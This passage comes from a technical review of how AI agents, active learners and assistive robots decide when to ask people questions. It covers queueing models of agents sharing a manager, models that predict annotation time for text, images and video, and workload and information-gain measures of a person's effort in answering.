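In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, the cost was at most 1.13 times the optimum. With larger fleets, the index did better than helping whichever robots were stuck or looking one or two steps ahead. The method also suits a changing fleet, because adding a robot requires computing only that robot's index.

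### Agents that search, work or ask

Unlike a stuck robot, a software agent may find the missing information itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a procurement manager with several agents, each handling one purchase. Each agent doesn't know one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time, which may be in the records of earlier orders. In each period an agent can search the records or do a unit of work that doesn't depend on the requirement, such as calculating suppliers' prices. It can also send the manager a question and keep searching or working while it waits. The manager is available in each period with probability a and, when available, answers at most one question. If the agent finds the requirement before the manager answers, it withdraws its question.

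The model has four charges:

- w for each period until a task is complete, with a higher w for a more urgent task;
- c for each search;
- κ for notifying the manager of a question;
- η for the manager's effort in answering.

A withdrawn question therefore adds κ to the total, but not η. The aim is to minimise the expected total over all the tasks. Answers and successful searches are always correct, and an agent never acts on a guess, so the model leaves out the easy corrections that made acting first the better choice in the travel example. The model also assumes that the manager's availability in one period doesn't affect availability in the next, although people often answer several questions in one sitting.

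Let p be the probability that the requirement is in the records, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

With p at 0.6 and α at 0.5, this falls from 30% to 21% and then 14%. An agent that has finished its other work and is waiting for an answer should keep searching in periods when the manager is unavailable as long as

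q(k) × (η + w/a) > c.

A successful search spares the manager from answering and avoids an average wait of 1/a periods. The formula omits the notification charge κ because the agent has already incurred it, but κ does affect when to ask. In one of the paper's examples, the agent should ask at once if κ is 1.5 or less, and only after three failed searches if κ is 8.

### Why an optimal agent may ask more

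Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking its question now than putting it off. Suppose w, κ and η are all 1, a search costs 0.1, and the manager is available half the time. The records hold the requirement with probability 0.5, and one search is enough to find out whether they do. The table gives the expected cost of each first move when the agent may search while its question is pending.

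| Work left | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no work left should search first, because a successful search finishes the task in one period. If a unit of work remains, the task takes at least two periods when the agent searches first, because the work is still to be done after a successful search. If the agent asks instead, it can work while it waits, and the task takes one period if the answer arrives in that time. Asking first is then better, and the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

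If an agent had to stop searching once it had asked, asking first would cost 4, and the agent would do better to search. Letting the agent keep searching and withdraw its question lowers the best cost from 3.60 to 3.55 and makes the manager answer more often.

The gain is small and depends on η. If η were 1.2 instead of 1, searching first and asking first would cost the same. The pattern is common, though. One more unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the single-task settings the researchers examined in which repeated searches can help. Withdrawal lowered the cost in all of these settings and raised the number of answers in 19% to 40% of them. A company that judges its agents by how rarely they ask could therefore end up with slower work and a higher total cost.

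### Why ranking the agents separately can fail

When several agents have questions, someone has to decide which one the manager answers first. Wang and colleagues prove that no score based only on a task's own details always picks the best question. This limits the simplest method, which is to give each question a score, as the Whittle index does for each robot.

In the example, the manager is always available and every agent has finished its other work. Task A has a delay cost of 4 per period, and the probability that its requirement is in the records is 0.75. Task B has a delay cost of 1 per period, and the probability that its requirement is in the records is 0.1. If these are the only tasks, the manager should answer A while B's agent searches, which has an expected cost of 6.10, compared with 6.135 for answering B first.

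Now add task C, with a delay cost of 0.5 and nothing in the records. If the manager answers A first, B's search will probably fail, leaving both B and C waiting. If the manager answers B first, A's agent will probably find its own requirement, and the manager can turn to C. Answering B first costs 7.36 and answering A first costs 7.65. Adding C therefore puts B ahead of A, although nothing about A or B has changed, so scoring each question separately cannot give the right order in both cases.

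Reversals like this are rare. In 3,942 random sets of three tasks, the third task reversed the order of the other two in 2.0% and changed which question the manager should answer first in 0.8%. The proof rules out a score that is always right, but a simple ranking can still work well, as it did for the robots.

### Pricing pairs of tasks

The researchers' own policy measures how much tasks get in each other's way, two at a time. Let Vᵢ be the lowest expected cost of task i if it had a manager to itself, and Vᵢⱼ the lowest expected cost of tasks i and j when they share one. The pairwise price of shared attention is

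Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ.

Suppose two agents with delay costs of 4 and 1 per period can only wait for a manager who is available half the time. The manager should answer the agent with the higher delay cost first. The other then waits two more periods on average, so the price is 2. A third agent with a delay cost of 0.5 adds a price of 1 for each of the other two, which brings the total to 4. This total equals the loss from sharing the manager, since the second agent loses 2 and the third loses another 2 by waiting four extra periods on average.

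The policy estimates the future cost of all the tasks by adding up the separate costs and the pairwise prices. In each period, it picks the actions that minimize the sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost. The estimate is exact when at most two requirements are missing. When no search can succeed, the policy's cost is at most twice the optimum.

Wang and colleagues tested it on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, for which they could compute the optimum. They compared it with a policy that ignores congestion by planning as if every task had its own manager.

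| Policy | Mean gap to optimal cost | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise prices | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Ignores congestion | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always asks, never searches | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Searches once, then asks | 43.1% | 138.3% |

With so few tasks, ignoring congestion usually does little harm, but it does more as more agents compete for the manager. In simulations of larger sets, the saving from using pairwise prices instead of ignoring congestion grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. Nobody can compute the optimum for 48 tasks, so these figures don't show how much room for improvement remains. The policy that uses pairwise prices also needs estimates of how often the manager is available and how often searches succeed, and poor estimates hurt it more in some cases than in others.

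The saving comes mostly from searching more and asking less. With 48 tasks, the policy used 5.1 fewer answers than the one that ignores congestion. This is compatible with the finding that an optimal agent may ask more. An agent gains from asking early, but doing so delays the other agents in the queue, and only a policy that charges for that delay will take it into account.

A small trial with real language-model agents illustrates the effect. Agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol worked in sets of four, each choosing a supplier, while a script played the manager. In one setting, the manager was available a quarter of the time, a search cost 1.5, and the first search succeeded with probability 0.24. For a single agent with nothing else to do, a successful search saves an answer charge of 0.5 and an average wait of four periods at 1 each. The search is therefore worth about 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08, less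 than it costs. If another agent is waiting behind it, success also spares that agent about four periods, so the search is worth about 2.04, more than it costs. The policy that ignores congestion never searched, while the pairwise policy made 3.6 searches per set and had an 11.2% lower cost on average.

That average is imprecise because there were only ten sets per setting and the standard deviation between sets was 27.2 points, although the model predicts a similar saving of 9.4%. When the manager was always available and searches were just as expensive, both policies asked every question without searching, one per period, and their costs were equal.

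## Whether answering time can be predicted before asking

A learner that divides a question's benefit by the seconds it takes to answer, or subtracts a price per second, needs to know the answering time before it asks, but a project can measure that time only after the person has answered. Tomanek and Hahn avoided this problem by giving their learner times that annotators had already recorded. A learner in a real project needs a cost model, a function that predicts the effort of a question from what the system knows before it asks.

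Active learning can lose all its savings if it ignores how long each answer takes. In *Active Learning with a Human In The Loop*, Clancy, Bayer and Kozierok (2012) used a basic task, marking names in text, to test selection methods that researchers widely believed to reduce cost. They found that the savings disappeared once they counted the true cost of the annotators' work. In the astronomy abstracts, by contrast, the selected sentences were slower to label but probably not slow enough to cancel the saving.

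### What recorded times look like

Settles, Craven and Friedland gathered timings for four kinds of item in *Active Learning with Real Annotation Costs* (2008). Annotators took an average of 492 seconds on a news article, 32 seconds on a photograph, 27 seconds on an email signature, and 7.6 seconds to judge whether a sentence was speculative. In all four collections the standard deviation was more than half the mean. A learner that assumed a collection's average time for every item in it would therefore have a typical error of more than half that average.

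Some of the variation came from the annotators, who worked at different speeds and tended to get faster early on and then keep a stable pace. A cost model fitted to the first session will therefore overestimate later times. This error doesn't change the ranking by benefit per second if the annotator speeds up by the same proportion on every item. But a learner that subtracts cost from benefit will stop asking too soon if it still uses the slow early times.

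Order also affected answering times in *Modeling annotation time to reduce workload in comparative effectiveness reviews* (2010), which describes doctors who screen several thousand citations to find the studies that belong in a review. On a simple topic, an experienced reviewer needs about 40 hours for 5,000 abstracts, or roughly 29 seconds each. The screening tool recorded the reviewers' times, which depended on both the length of a citation and its place in the sequence. The system performed better when the researchers gave the learner the timing data and terms that reviewers had marked as signs of relevance, but that improvement is for both kinds of information together.

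Settles and colleagues also separate two kinds of noise. Jitter is small variation from causes such as fatigue or a slow computer. Pauses cause large variation, as when the annotator answers the phone with an item open. Both affect short items more. A jitter of 2 seconds is about a quarter of the average time for a sentence but less than half a percent of the average time for an article. A one-minute pause adds 12% to the time for an average article, but one such pause in every ten sentences raises the average time per sentence from 7.6 seconds to 13.6.

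A project should include pauses in its answering times when predicting when the work will finish, since interruptions such as phone calls will continue, but leave them out when estimating the effort of labelling a sentence. It isn't always possible to separate interruptions from thinking time using the log, because an annotator who stares at a hard sentence for a minute leaves the same record as one who has left the room.

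### How well a perfect model could do

In the most discouraging result from Settles and colleagues, different annotators' times on the same sentences correlated only weakly, at 0.26 to 0.33. One annotator's slowness on a sentence was therefore a poor guide to whether another would be slow on it.

This puts a ceiling on any model that looks only at the sentence. Suppose that each recorded time is the sum of an average, a part that belongs to the sentence, and a remainder that belongs to the annotator on that occasion:

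time = average + sentence part + remainder.

If what remains of two annotators' times after removing the part due to the sentence is unrelated and equally variable, the correlation between their times equals the share of the variance (the squared standard deviation) that comes from the sentence. That share is between 26% and 33% here, so even a perfect model of the sentences would leave at least 67% of the variance unexplained. Its typical error would be at least √0.67, or about 82%, of the error from always predicting the average.

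The ceiling applies to a single model used for all annotators. A model fitted to one person can do better if that person is always slow on certain sentences, such as those with legal terms, but it needs that person's timings. A few long pauses could also have lowered the correlations, in which case the sentences affected answering time more than the correlations indicate.

Settles and colleagues nevertheless found that a model could sometimes predict answering times accurately from only a few timed items. Their regression models, which learn a formula from examples, used simple features of each item and predicted better than a formula based on length alone. But more accurate times didn't make the ratio of usefulness to time work well on their sequence-labelling tasks, probably in part because of the usefulness score.

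Random variation matters less for a long item because its total time is the sum of many small steps. Suppose an article needs 64 judgements, each taking 7.6 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 3.8 seconds. The average total is 486 seconds, close to the 492 recorded for news articles. If the judgements vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is 3.8 × √64, or about 30 seconds. The standard deviation is therefore 50% of the average time for one judgement and about 6% for the article.

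A learner that knew how many judgements an article needs could closely predict how long it takes to annotate. This assumes that the times for separate judgements are independent, which is optimistic because a tired annotator is slow on many judgements in a row. The number of judgements is harder to get, because the learner needs it before anyone has read the article.

### Corrections make the time depend on the model

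Counting is especially hard when a program labels the text first and a person corrects it. Ringger, Carmen and colleagues (2008) measured this kind of work over the web in *Assessing the Costs of Machine-Assisted Corpus Annotation through a User Study*. Annotators of different skill levels corrected the program's tags, whose accuracy varied as it would during active learning while the model improves. The researchers produced one cost model for annotating a sentence at a time and another for annotating a word at a time, and they estimated hourly cost for different skill levels.

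The formula that Haertel and colleagues used to simulate annotators depends on the same two quantities, the length of the sentence and the number of tags corrected. The learner can measure the length before asking, but it has to estimate the number of corrections because the annotator hasn't checked the tags yet. It can do this by adding up the chance of error for each word. For 20 words with a 5% chance of error each, the expected number of corrections is one.

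The expected number of corrections falls as the model learns. If 30% of the tags are wrong at the start, a 20-word sentence needs six corrections, and the formula gives a time of about 130. At 5%, the sentence needs one correction and the time is about 108. The same sentence now takes 17% less time to label, so a project has to keep updating its predictions. The learner also relies here on the model's own confidence, which tends to be least reliable early on.

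Even with the right formula, the time a single sentence will take is hard to predict. If the random variation in the simulated times is normally distributed, a 40-word sentence will take longer than a 20-word sentence with the same number of wrong tags only about 70% of the time. The average time is much easier to predict, since its standard error drops to about 5% of the predicted time with about 160 sentences of the same kind. A project can therefore use a model to plan its total hours even if that model is of little help in choosing between two sentences.

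Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, applied an hourly cost model from a user study to active learning and found that the best method depended on how they measured cost. Active learning reached a tagging accuracy of 96.5% in 77% fewer modelled hours than random choice. The 77% figure depends on how accurate the model's averages are.

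### Watching where annotators look

Length and the number of corrections are easy to measure, but they don't explain why one phrase takes longer than another of the same length. In *A Cognitive Cost Model of Annotations Based on Eye-Tracking Data* (2010), Tomanek, Hahn and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 20 students with no annotation experience as they marked the names of people, places and organisations in newspaper articles about plane crashes. The students all labelled the same 80 highlighted phrases, but half saw the whole article and half saw only the sentence containing the phrase.

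The researchers classed a phrase as hard in meaning if it contained a rare word, and as hard in structure if its grammatical tree had many parts. They then checked the sorting by hand. For example, they counted "spokeswoman Arlene" as easy, even though "Arlene" is rare, because the job title shows that a person's name follows. The table gives the average seconds per phrase.

| Phrase | Whole article shown | One sentence shown |
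|---|---|---|
| Common words, simple structure | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Rare word, simple structure | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| Common words, complex structure | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Rare word, complex structure | 14.2 | 13.5 |

The hardest phrases took about three and a half times as long as the easiest. Not all of this effect can be attributed to structure, because the complex phrases also contained more words that might be names. The 20 hardest phrases had 62 such words, compared with 36 in the 20 easiest.

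Showing the whole article instead of one sentence made little difference. Students averaged 9.2 seconds with the article and 8.6 with the sentence, a gap well within chance, and both groups averaged 30.8 errors. Their eye movements explain why, since on average only about a third of the students looked at the text above the sentence and 16% looked below it. They looked further into the surrounding text when a phrase contained a rare word. To label "Roselawn accident", for example, a student had to find out from the rest of the article that Roselawn is a place.

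Annotators scanned for hints and did not read everything on the screen, which counts against using document length to estimate answering time. When the researchers tried the number of paragraphs, sentences and words in the article as features, none had a significant effect on the predictions.

The researchers built a cost model from these observations and tested it on 15,203 phrases that two other annotators had labelled. The simple version used word and character counts and features such as capital letters and punctuation. The full version added measures of rarity, ambiguity and grammatical complexity, the number of words that might be names, and whether the phrase contained an abbreviation. A program can compute all 17 features from unlabelled text.

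The simple model explained 47% of the variance in one annotator's times and 46% in the other's, while the full model explained 63% and 62%. The simple model's typical error is about 73% of the error from always predicting the average, and the full model's is about 61%. The extra features are clearly worth including, since they require only computation, but over a third of the variance remains unexplained.

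The strongest predictor in the formula, by far, was the number of words that might be names. Each one added about 930 to the predicted time, presumably in milliseconds, and an abbreviation added about 760. Each additional word of any kind subtracted about 300 when everything else stayed the same. Annotators seem to pass quickly over words that are obviously not names, so a long phrase full of them takes less time than its length suggests.

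These conditions favour prediction. The two annotators worked in quiet surroundings and completed each block of phrases without a break, which removes most pauses. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each annotator, which avoids the limit on how accurate a shared model can be. In the eye-tracking experiment, the fastest student averaged 3.6 seconds per phrase and the slowest 18.9. That gap is wider than the one between the easiest and hardest phrases, so a single model for all 20 students would have been wrong about most of them. Tomanek and colleagues did not use the predictions to choose labels, which they name as the next thing to study.

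### Images

Images give a learner more information for predicting answering time, because some kinds of labelling take far longer than others. Early methods based the cost only on the kind of labelling. For example, *Multi-Level Active Prediction of Useful Image Annotations for Recognition* (Vijayanarasimhan and Grauman, 2008) gave each type of annotation its own cost, which was the same for every image. The same researchers then tried to predict the time for each image.

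People can roughly tell at a glance whether it will be hard to outline everything in a photograph. In *What's It Going to Cost You?*, Vijayanarasimhan and Grauman asked whether a program could do the same from low-level features of the image. They timed anonymous web users segmenting images (dividing each picture into the objects it shows) and trained a model to separate the quick images from the slow ones. Their learner could ask for the label of one region, a tag for the whole image, or a complete segmentation. It weighed each request's expected reduction in risk, much as in *Selective Supervision*, against its predicted effort, and chose the one with the best trade-off.

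They report that the program learned to predict the times reliably, and that active learning gained more when it took them into account. This is the most direct evidence that a prediction made before asking can improve the choice of questions, but it comes from a task that suits prediction. Outlining objects takes many small movements, and the clutter in a picture is visible before anyone starts.

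Sometimes the system only has to predict whether a quick answer will be good enough. Jain and Grauman (2013), in *Predicting Sufficient Annotation Strength for Interactive Foreground Segmentation*, train a model to predict whether a program can cut an object out of an image from a rough hint, such as a box drawn around it, or needs a careful outline. Among 101 crowd workers, a box took 7 seconds on average, a rough contour 20, and a tight outline 54. If someone draws the box first and the outline only if the box fails, the expected time is 7 + (1 − p) × 54 seconds, where p is the chance that the box is enough. This is faster than going straight to the outline whenever p is above about 13%. The averages are so far apart that errors in predicting the time for a particular image hardly affect the decision.

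### A long task that resisted prediction

The results in *FOCAL* (Kokilepersaud, Logan and colleagues, 2023) don't support the expectation that labelling time is even easier to predict for video, where one clip can take a whole working week and random variation should average out. Annotators drew boxes around cars, pedestrians and other objects in 126 clips of city streets in Michigan. A software platform recorded the hours spent on each clip, including the time others spent checking the labels, and the researchers compared these hours with facts about the clips.

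| Property of the clip | Correlation with hours |
|---|---|
| Number of objects | 0.31 |
| Number of pedestrians | 0.26 |
| How much objects hide each other | 0.25 |
| Number of frames | 0.21 |
| Amount of motion | 0.21 |
| Time of day | 0.11 |

Based on the squared correlations, a straight-line formula using the number of frames would explain about 4% of the variance in answering time, and one using the number of objects about 10%. Simple counts predicted answering time much better for the newspaper phrases, even though those took only seconds.

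The labelling tool accounts for a good part of the difference. An annotator draws boxes in some frames, and the tool fills in the frames between them. A long clip of cars moving smoothly may need few boxes, while a short one in which pedestrians pass behind parked cars may need a correction every few frames, so the number of judgements doesn't follow from the number of frames or objects. Checking adds hours that depend on how many mistakes the annotator made. The researchers also chose clips of fairly similar length, which limits how much length could affect the time, although the lengths still had a mean of 812 frames and a standard deviation of 368.

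Among the 20 clips that took longest, the time taken correlated negatively with the number of objects (−0.37), and the researchers conclude that complicated interactions between objects make a clip slow. This is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. With 20 clips, chance is a reasonable explanation for any correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44, and choosing the clips by how long they took also distorts the correlation.

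Kokilepersaud and colleagues also looked for a rule that would choose clips that are quick to label without knowing their labeling times. Taking the shortest clip first did not help, and its total labeling time was closer to that of the slowest possible selection than the fastest. The best rule alternated between the clips with the least and the most motion. After 12 rounds it had taken just under 500 hours of labeling, 113 hours (about 18%) less than the least time-consuming ordinary active learning method, and the resulting models were about equally accurate.

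Motion correlates with hours as weakly as length does, so it is surprising that one rule worked and the other failed. Each total included only about 13 clips, so one or two unusual clips could account for much of the gap. The advantage also disappeared at a higher accuracy target, where choosing by entropy took the fewest hours. None of the rules was fitted to recorded hours, and a formula that combined objects, hidden objects and motion might predict better than any one of them.

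The system can therefore predict which items will take long when it can count the judgements they need. This works for an outline in a cluttered photograph or a phrase with several possible names, but not for a clip labelled with the help of a tool, or for a short judgement such as whether a sentence is speculative, where most of the variation comes from the annotator. *CEMA Cost-Efficient Machine-Assisted Document Annotations*, by Yuan, Kao and Wu, presents a method for long, specialised documents that need trained annotators. The method estimates the human cost of each document and selects the set that best balances cost and accuracy. A cost model makes sense for such documents because even a rough estimate can separate a ten-minute document from one that takes an hour.

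### Predicting the effort of an answer in conversation

Unlike a learner with a pool of documents, an assistant that asks a user about their wishes writes the question itself, so it knows exactly how much the user will have to read. But it can't know how long the user will need to think and write.

REVOIR, the assistant from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, simulates the reply and charges for its words, so it charges more for a question that invites a paragraph than for one that invites a single word. But like other charges based on length, it misses the time a person spends deciding what to answer. "Which of your two daughters should get the window seat?" takes one word to answer but may take a phone call to decide. The tests used simulated users, so they also gave no answering times to check the charge against.

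Ramirez-Loaiza and colleagues timed people labelling film reviews. Their average times fit a formula of about 5 seconds plus an eighth of a second for each word shown, to within about a second and a half. The fixed part is the time to look at a new item, decide and respond. If conversation resembles labelling in this respect, estimates of effort should include a fixed amount of time for each question, which REVOIR's word budgets leave out. Five short questions should then count as more effort than one question of the same total length.

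An assistant can also predict answering time better by limiting the possible answers. With yes-or-no questions like those of Dong and colleagues, writing the reply takes little effort, and about the same each time. The rest of the time goes to thinking, which the recorded times show is the hardest part to predict for a short judgement. The assistant can learn a user's average over many questions, but it will seldom know which of two short questions will take that user longer.

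## Whether time is the right measure of effort

Even if an assistant could predict exactly how long a person would take to answer each question, it would know only part of the effort involved. Answering time can represent total effort only if mental work and interruption increase and decrease with it.

The arguments for measuring effort in seconds are mostly practical. A program can record time without asking the person anything, and a wage converts it into money. For a paid annotator who labels similar items all day, time is also what the employer pays for.

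The main objection to measuring effort by time is that a question can be quick but tiring, or slow but pleasant. Herde and colleagues describe annotators who judge how much extra solar power a local electricity grid can take, and note that an annotator may be reluctant to answer a question that is too difficult. Someone may decline a hard question in a few seconds, and it would then appear in a log of answering times as one of the easiest.

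Suppose an annotator can draw a box around a car in 40 seconds while listening to the radio, or decide in 10 seconds whether a comment is a threat. They rate the mental demand of each task from 0 to 1, giving the box 0.2 and the comment 0.6. If the two labels are equally useful, a learner that measures effort in seconds selects the comment, while one that uses the ratings selects the box.

The rating describes how demanding the work was while it lasted, but not how long it took. Multiplying the rating by the seconds gives 8 for the box and 6 for the comment, so the comment is better again. But this assumes that a rating of 0.6 means three times as much demand as a rating of 0.2, and raters may not mean that.

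The table compares the measures that researchers have used or proposed.

| Measure | What it captures | How a system gets it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | How long the person is busy | From a log, after the answer | How demanding the work is |
| Words or actions | How much the person reads, types or clicks | By counting or forecasting them | Thinking |
| Reported workload | How demanding the person found the question | From a survey, then a model | How long the work lasted |
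| Uncertainty of the answer | How hard it is to choose between the options | From its own model of the person | The work of looking something up |

REVOIR's word budget is a measure of the second kind. Sensors that track heart rate, pupils or brain activity can also estimate workload, but they add a burden of their own.

### Equal time, unequal demand

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) gave 388 participants a fixed five minutes to tell a system about their preferences, then asked them to rate how mentally demanding this was from 1 to 7. Some participants labelled examples, some answered yes-or-no or open-ended questions from the language model GPT-4, and some wrote a short paragraph. GPT-4 then had to predict each person's decisions on one of three topics: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of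 bread, or which email addresses a website should accept.

Participants generally found the interactive methods less demanding than writing a paragraph, especially labelling examples and answering yes-or-no questions. A learner that measured effort in seconds would have treated five minutes of any method as equally demanding. Li and colleagues suggest the number of words typed as a possible measure of effort. That measure would probably have captured some of the difference, since a yes-or-no answer can be one word long.

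Two features of the study weaken the comparison. A different group of only 20 to 30 participants rated each combination of method and topic, and the groups may have used the scale differently. The question's wording also changed, from how demanding it was to write the answer to how demanding it was to interact with the chatbot.

The easier methods didn't give worse information. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the paragraphs did on all three topics, although the study was too small to establish this for the question about stealing bread. On email addresses, predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one that ended in ".edu". Under either measure of effort, a system would prefer a method that is both less demanding and more informative.

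The choice of measure matters more for the articles, where GPT-4's questions, particularly the open-ended ones, gave significantly better predictions than labelling examples from a pool. Labelling was among the less demanding methods, so a system that gave enough weight to mental demand might still have chosen labelling. Li and colleagues include the burden on the person in their formula for a good method, but their experiments compared accuracy at equal time and reported the ratings of mental demand separately.

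### A workload model for a feeding robot

In *To Ask or Not To Ask* (not the paper of the same name by Pugnana and colleagues), Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) used reported workload to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. The robot arm picks up food for people who cannot feed themselves. For each piece, it either chooses one of six ways of using its fork or asks the person which one to use.

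To find out how demanding such questions are, the researchers ran an online study with 89 people without mobility limitations, 14 people with them, and three occupational therapists who simulated having such limitations. Participants did sums, transcribed video or had no other task while a "robot" asked them something every one or two minutes. They answered by picking from a list, drawing a box around a food item, or writing an explanation, such as why the robot had failed to pick something up.

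After each question, participants filled in a short version of the NASA Task Load Index, a widely used workload questionnaire. The researchers rescaled three of the ratings and combined them:

workload = 0.4 × mental demand + 0.2 × feeling hurried + 0.4 × effort.

Rescaled ratings of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 give a workload of 0.45. People with mobility limitations and the therapists averaged 0.40, and the other participants averaged 0.36. The formula doesn't include how long the answer took.

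A robot can't survey its user after every question during a meal, so it has to predict the ratings. Banerjee and colleagues fitted a formula that adds a share of the person's starting workload to a weight for each recent question, which depends on the question's difficulty, the kind of answer and the other task. For the 89 people without limitations, its typical error was about 0.24 and the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.29, so it explained roughly a third of the variance. The best models of annotation time for newspaper phrases explained over 60%, but they had the advantage of being fitted separately to each annotator.

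Fatigue is one of the main reasons to measure effort with ratings rather than seconds, but versions of the formula that included questions from up to five minutes earlier predicted no better than one that used only the current question and the starting workload. Each part of the study lasted only five and a half minutes and had a handful of questions, so it was probably too short to show fatigue.

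The robot's rule compares the predicted workload with how wrong its own choice might be. For each way of using the fork, it estimates the chance of success and a margin of error. It then computes the gap

G = (highest plausible value for the second-best action) − (lowest plausible value for the best action)

and asks if G is greater than w × predicted workload. Suppose the best action has an estimated success rate of 0.70 ± 0.15 and the next 0.60 ± 0.20. The gap is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. If the predicted workload is 0.4 and w is 0.5, the price is 0.2, so the robot asks. After more attempts the margins might shrink to 0.05 each, which brings the gap down to zero, and the robot acts by itself. The number w converts workload into success, so this method needs an exchange rate too. The researchers chose it by trying different values on other foods.

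In simulations, how often the robot asked depended heavily on whose ratings the formula came from. The table gives results for one setting, in which success counted somewhat more than workload.

| Source of the ratings | Foods the robot asked about | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| People without limitations | 87% | 0.67 |
| Everyone | 67% | 0.50 |
| People with limitations and therapists | 33% | 0.34 |

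Banerjee and colleagues take the falling share of questions as a sign that their method responds to higher workload. But the two groups' average ratings differed by only 0.04, and the fitted formulas produced a much larger gap. When the robot always asked in a simulated session, one formula predicted that workload would fall from 0.5 to about 0.23, and the other predicted that it would rise to 1. The researchers had also constrained the weights so that a question could never lower the predicted workload, and they acknowledge that the predictions over time are not always intuitive. The drop in questions therefore probably reflects the formulas more than what people reported.

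The researchers then tested a real robot with 19 people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis. Each plate held a piece of banana, carrot and cantaloupe, and the robot had up to three attempts at each.

| Robot | Foods picked up, of 3 | Questions per plate | Rise in reported workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 2.00 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Weighs the gap against workload | 2.53 | 1.74 | 0.21 |
| Always asks | 2.68 | 3 | 0.39 |

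The robot that weighed the gap against workload mostly asked about the banana, which is soft and needs a tilted fork, and handled the other foods alone. It picked up 26% more food than the robot that never asked, and its users' reported workload rose about half as much as with the robot that always asked. Both differences are statistically significant.

This is good evidence for asking selectively, but it hardly tests the workload formula. The robot treated every question as an easy multiple-choice question to someone with no other task, and it assumed that everyone started with a workload of 0.5. For the participant with multiple sclerosis, it used a formula without memory, so every question carried the same penalty. For the other 18, the penalty could vary only with the last few steps. Banerjee and colleagues didn't compare the robot with one that used a fixed penalty per question, which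 might have done as well.

The participant with multiple sclerosis gave low workload ratings to all three robots. Banerjee and colleagues suggest this was because the questions were simple and the participant often asks for help in daily life. The participant also said that wearing sensors to measure workload would add stress. The researchers list known problems with the workload questionnaire, including that it is subjective and combines ratings into one score.

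### Questions a person can answer with confidence

A system can also estimate how hard a question is without timing or surveying people. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studies robots that learn what a person wants by showing two movements and asking which is better. Some earlier robots chose the pair expected to rule out the most candidate preferences, a method called volume removal. If such a robot knew only that the right speed for reaching towards a plate was between 0 and 10 metres per second, it might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The question splits the possibilities in half, but the person can hardly tell the two movements apart.

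Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same movement twice gets the highest possible score under volume removal. They argue that the method works in practice only because the search for the best pair usually ends on a different pair.

Their alternative is to choose the question with the highest information gain:

information gain = (robot's uncertainty about the answer) − (person's average uncertainty when answering).

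Both terms are in bits, and the answer to a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Suppose the robot thinks the person is equally likely to want slow or fast movement. If it shows 4.9 and 5.1, the person chooses more or less at random whichever speed they want, so the gain is about 1 − 1 = 0. If it shows a slow and a fast movement and the person picks the one they want 95% of the time, the gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71.

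The person's uncertainty comes from a standard model of choice, in which people pick the better option more often as the gap between the options grows. The person picks the better movement 52% of the time when the gap is 0.1 on the model's scale, and 95% of the time when it is 3.

In the experiments, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method for each task, in random order, and rated how easy it was to choose. Participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. These results support using answer uncertainty to find questions that feel easy, at least when people only have to compare two things on a screen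 or in front of them.

A confident answer can still take work. For example, a traveller can give their passport number with certainty but may have to go upstairs to find it. Information gain is lower for questions that the person can't answer reliably, but it doesn't account for the work of answering.

Suppose the robot's uncertainty is 1 bit and the person's is 0.3 bits for question A, and 0.7 and 0.1 bits for question B. A has the higher gain, 0.7 against 0.6, although it is harder to answer. If the person's uncertainty counted double, B would score higher, 0.5 against 0.4. Bıyık and colleagues suggest adding such a weight but leave it to future research.

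To account for effort, the researchers subtract a cost c(Q) from the information gain of question Q. The cost could stand for the time to answer, the number of similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret. This addresses Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' objection that information gain ignores differences in cost between questions. The robot stops asking when no question has a gain above its cost, and the researchers prove that this is the best time to stop.

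The proof works because answers have diminishing returns in bits, and a one-step rule stops at the right time when returns diminish. The traveller's unreliable replies were worth asking for only in pairs, so their returns don't diminish when the assistant values them by their effect on the booking. They do diminish when measured in bits, because even a single reply shifts the assistant's belief.

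The proof also assumes that a question's cost stays the same. If people get faster with practice, as the annotators timed by Settles and colleagues did, a question that isn't worth asking now may be worth asking later. And the cost has to be in bits, so someone must decide how many bits a minute of the person's time is worth.

The tests of the stopping rule didn't settle whether time is the right measure of effort. Bıyık and colleagues used a lower cost when the two movements differed mainly in one respect, such as speed, because such questions may be easier to interpret. To set the overall level, they simulated 100 users and averaged the costs at which the robot would stop once its learning about each user had levelled off. With 100 new simulated users, the rule stopped the questions close to the best point. This shows that the rule works for a given cost, but the cost came from the learning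 curve, not from anyone's effort.

### A cost for each kind of question

Different requests may also require different kinds of work from the person. The robot learner in *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) can ask for a demonstration of a movement, a correction to one, a choice between two, or a yes-or-no judgement of whether one is good. *INQUIRE* assigns each kind of request a cost and divides its information gain by the logarithm of that cost. The last two columns of the table show how many times as informative as a yes-or-no judgement each kind must be to score higher.

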